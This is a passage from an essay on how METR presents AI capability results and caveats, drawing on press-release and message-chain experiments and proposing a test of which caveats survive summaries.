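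The experiments give some reason to think that stating a figure's limits reduces attention less than evaluators fear. In the trial of press releases, 58% of those with claims that matched the evidence received news coverage, compared with 60% of the others. Releases with explicit caveats did at least as well as those without. But a health story that says "linked to" instead of "causes" still has a simple message, while replacing "doubling every seven months" with "No model succeeded more than 30% of the time" would have changed the message and hidden the trend that turned out to matter most. METR could have published both results in one image and kept the trend as the headline.

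An experiment also supports Kwa's expectation that the caveats will be lost to hype whatever METR does. Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues (2015) gave people information about the benefits and harms of an antibacterial chemical and had them pass it along chains of ten people. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and people reshaped them to fit what they already believed, so a list of limitations kept separate from a figure is unlikely to be passed along with it.

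Wording can still affect what people keep when they shorten a message. Someone who quotes only the number from the rewritten Mythos announcement will still give a defensible minimum, and someone who copies a chart with a shaded region will copy the warning too. METR could test this before its next release by showing different versions of an announcement to investors, officials and journalists, asking each to summarise it for a colleague, and counting how many of the seven caveats remain in the summaries.
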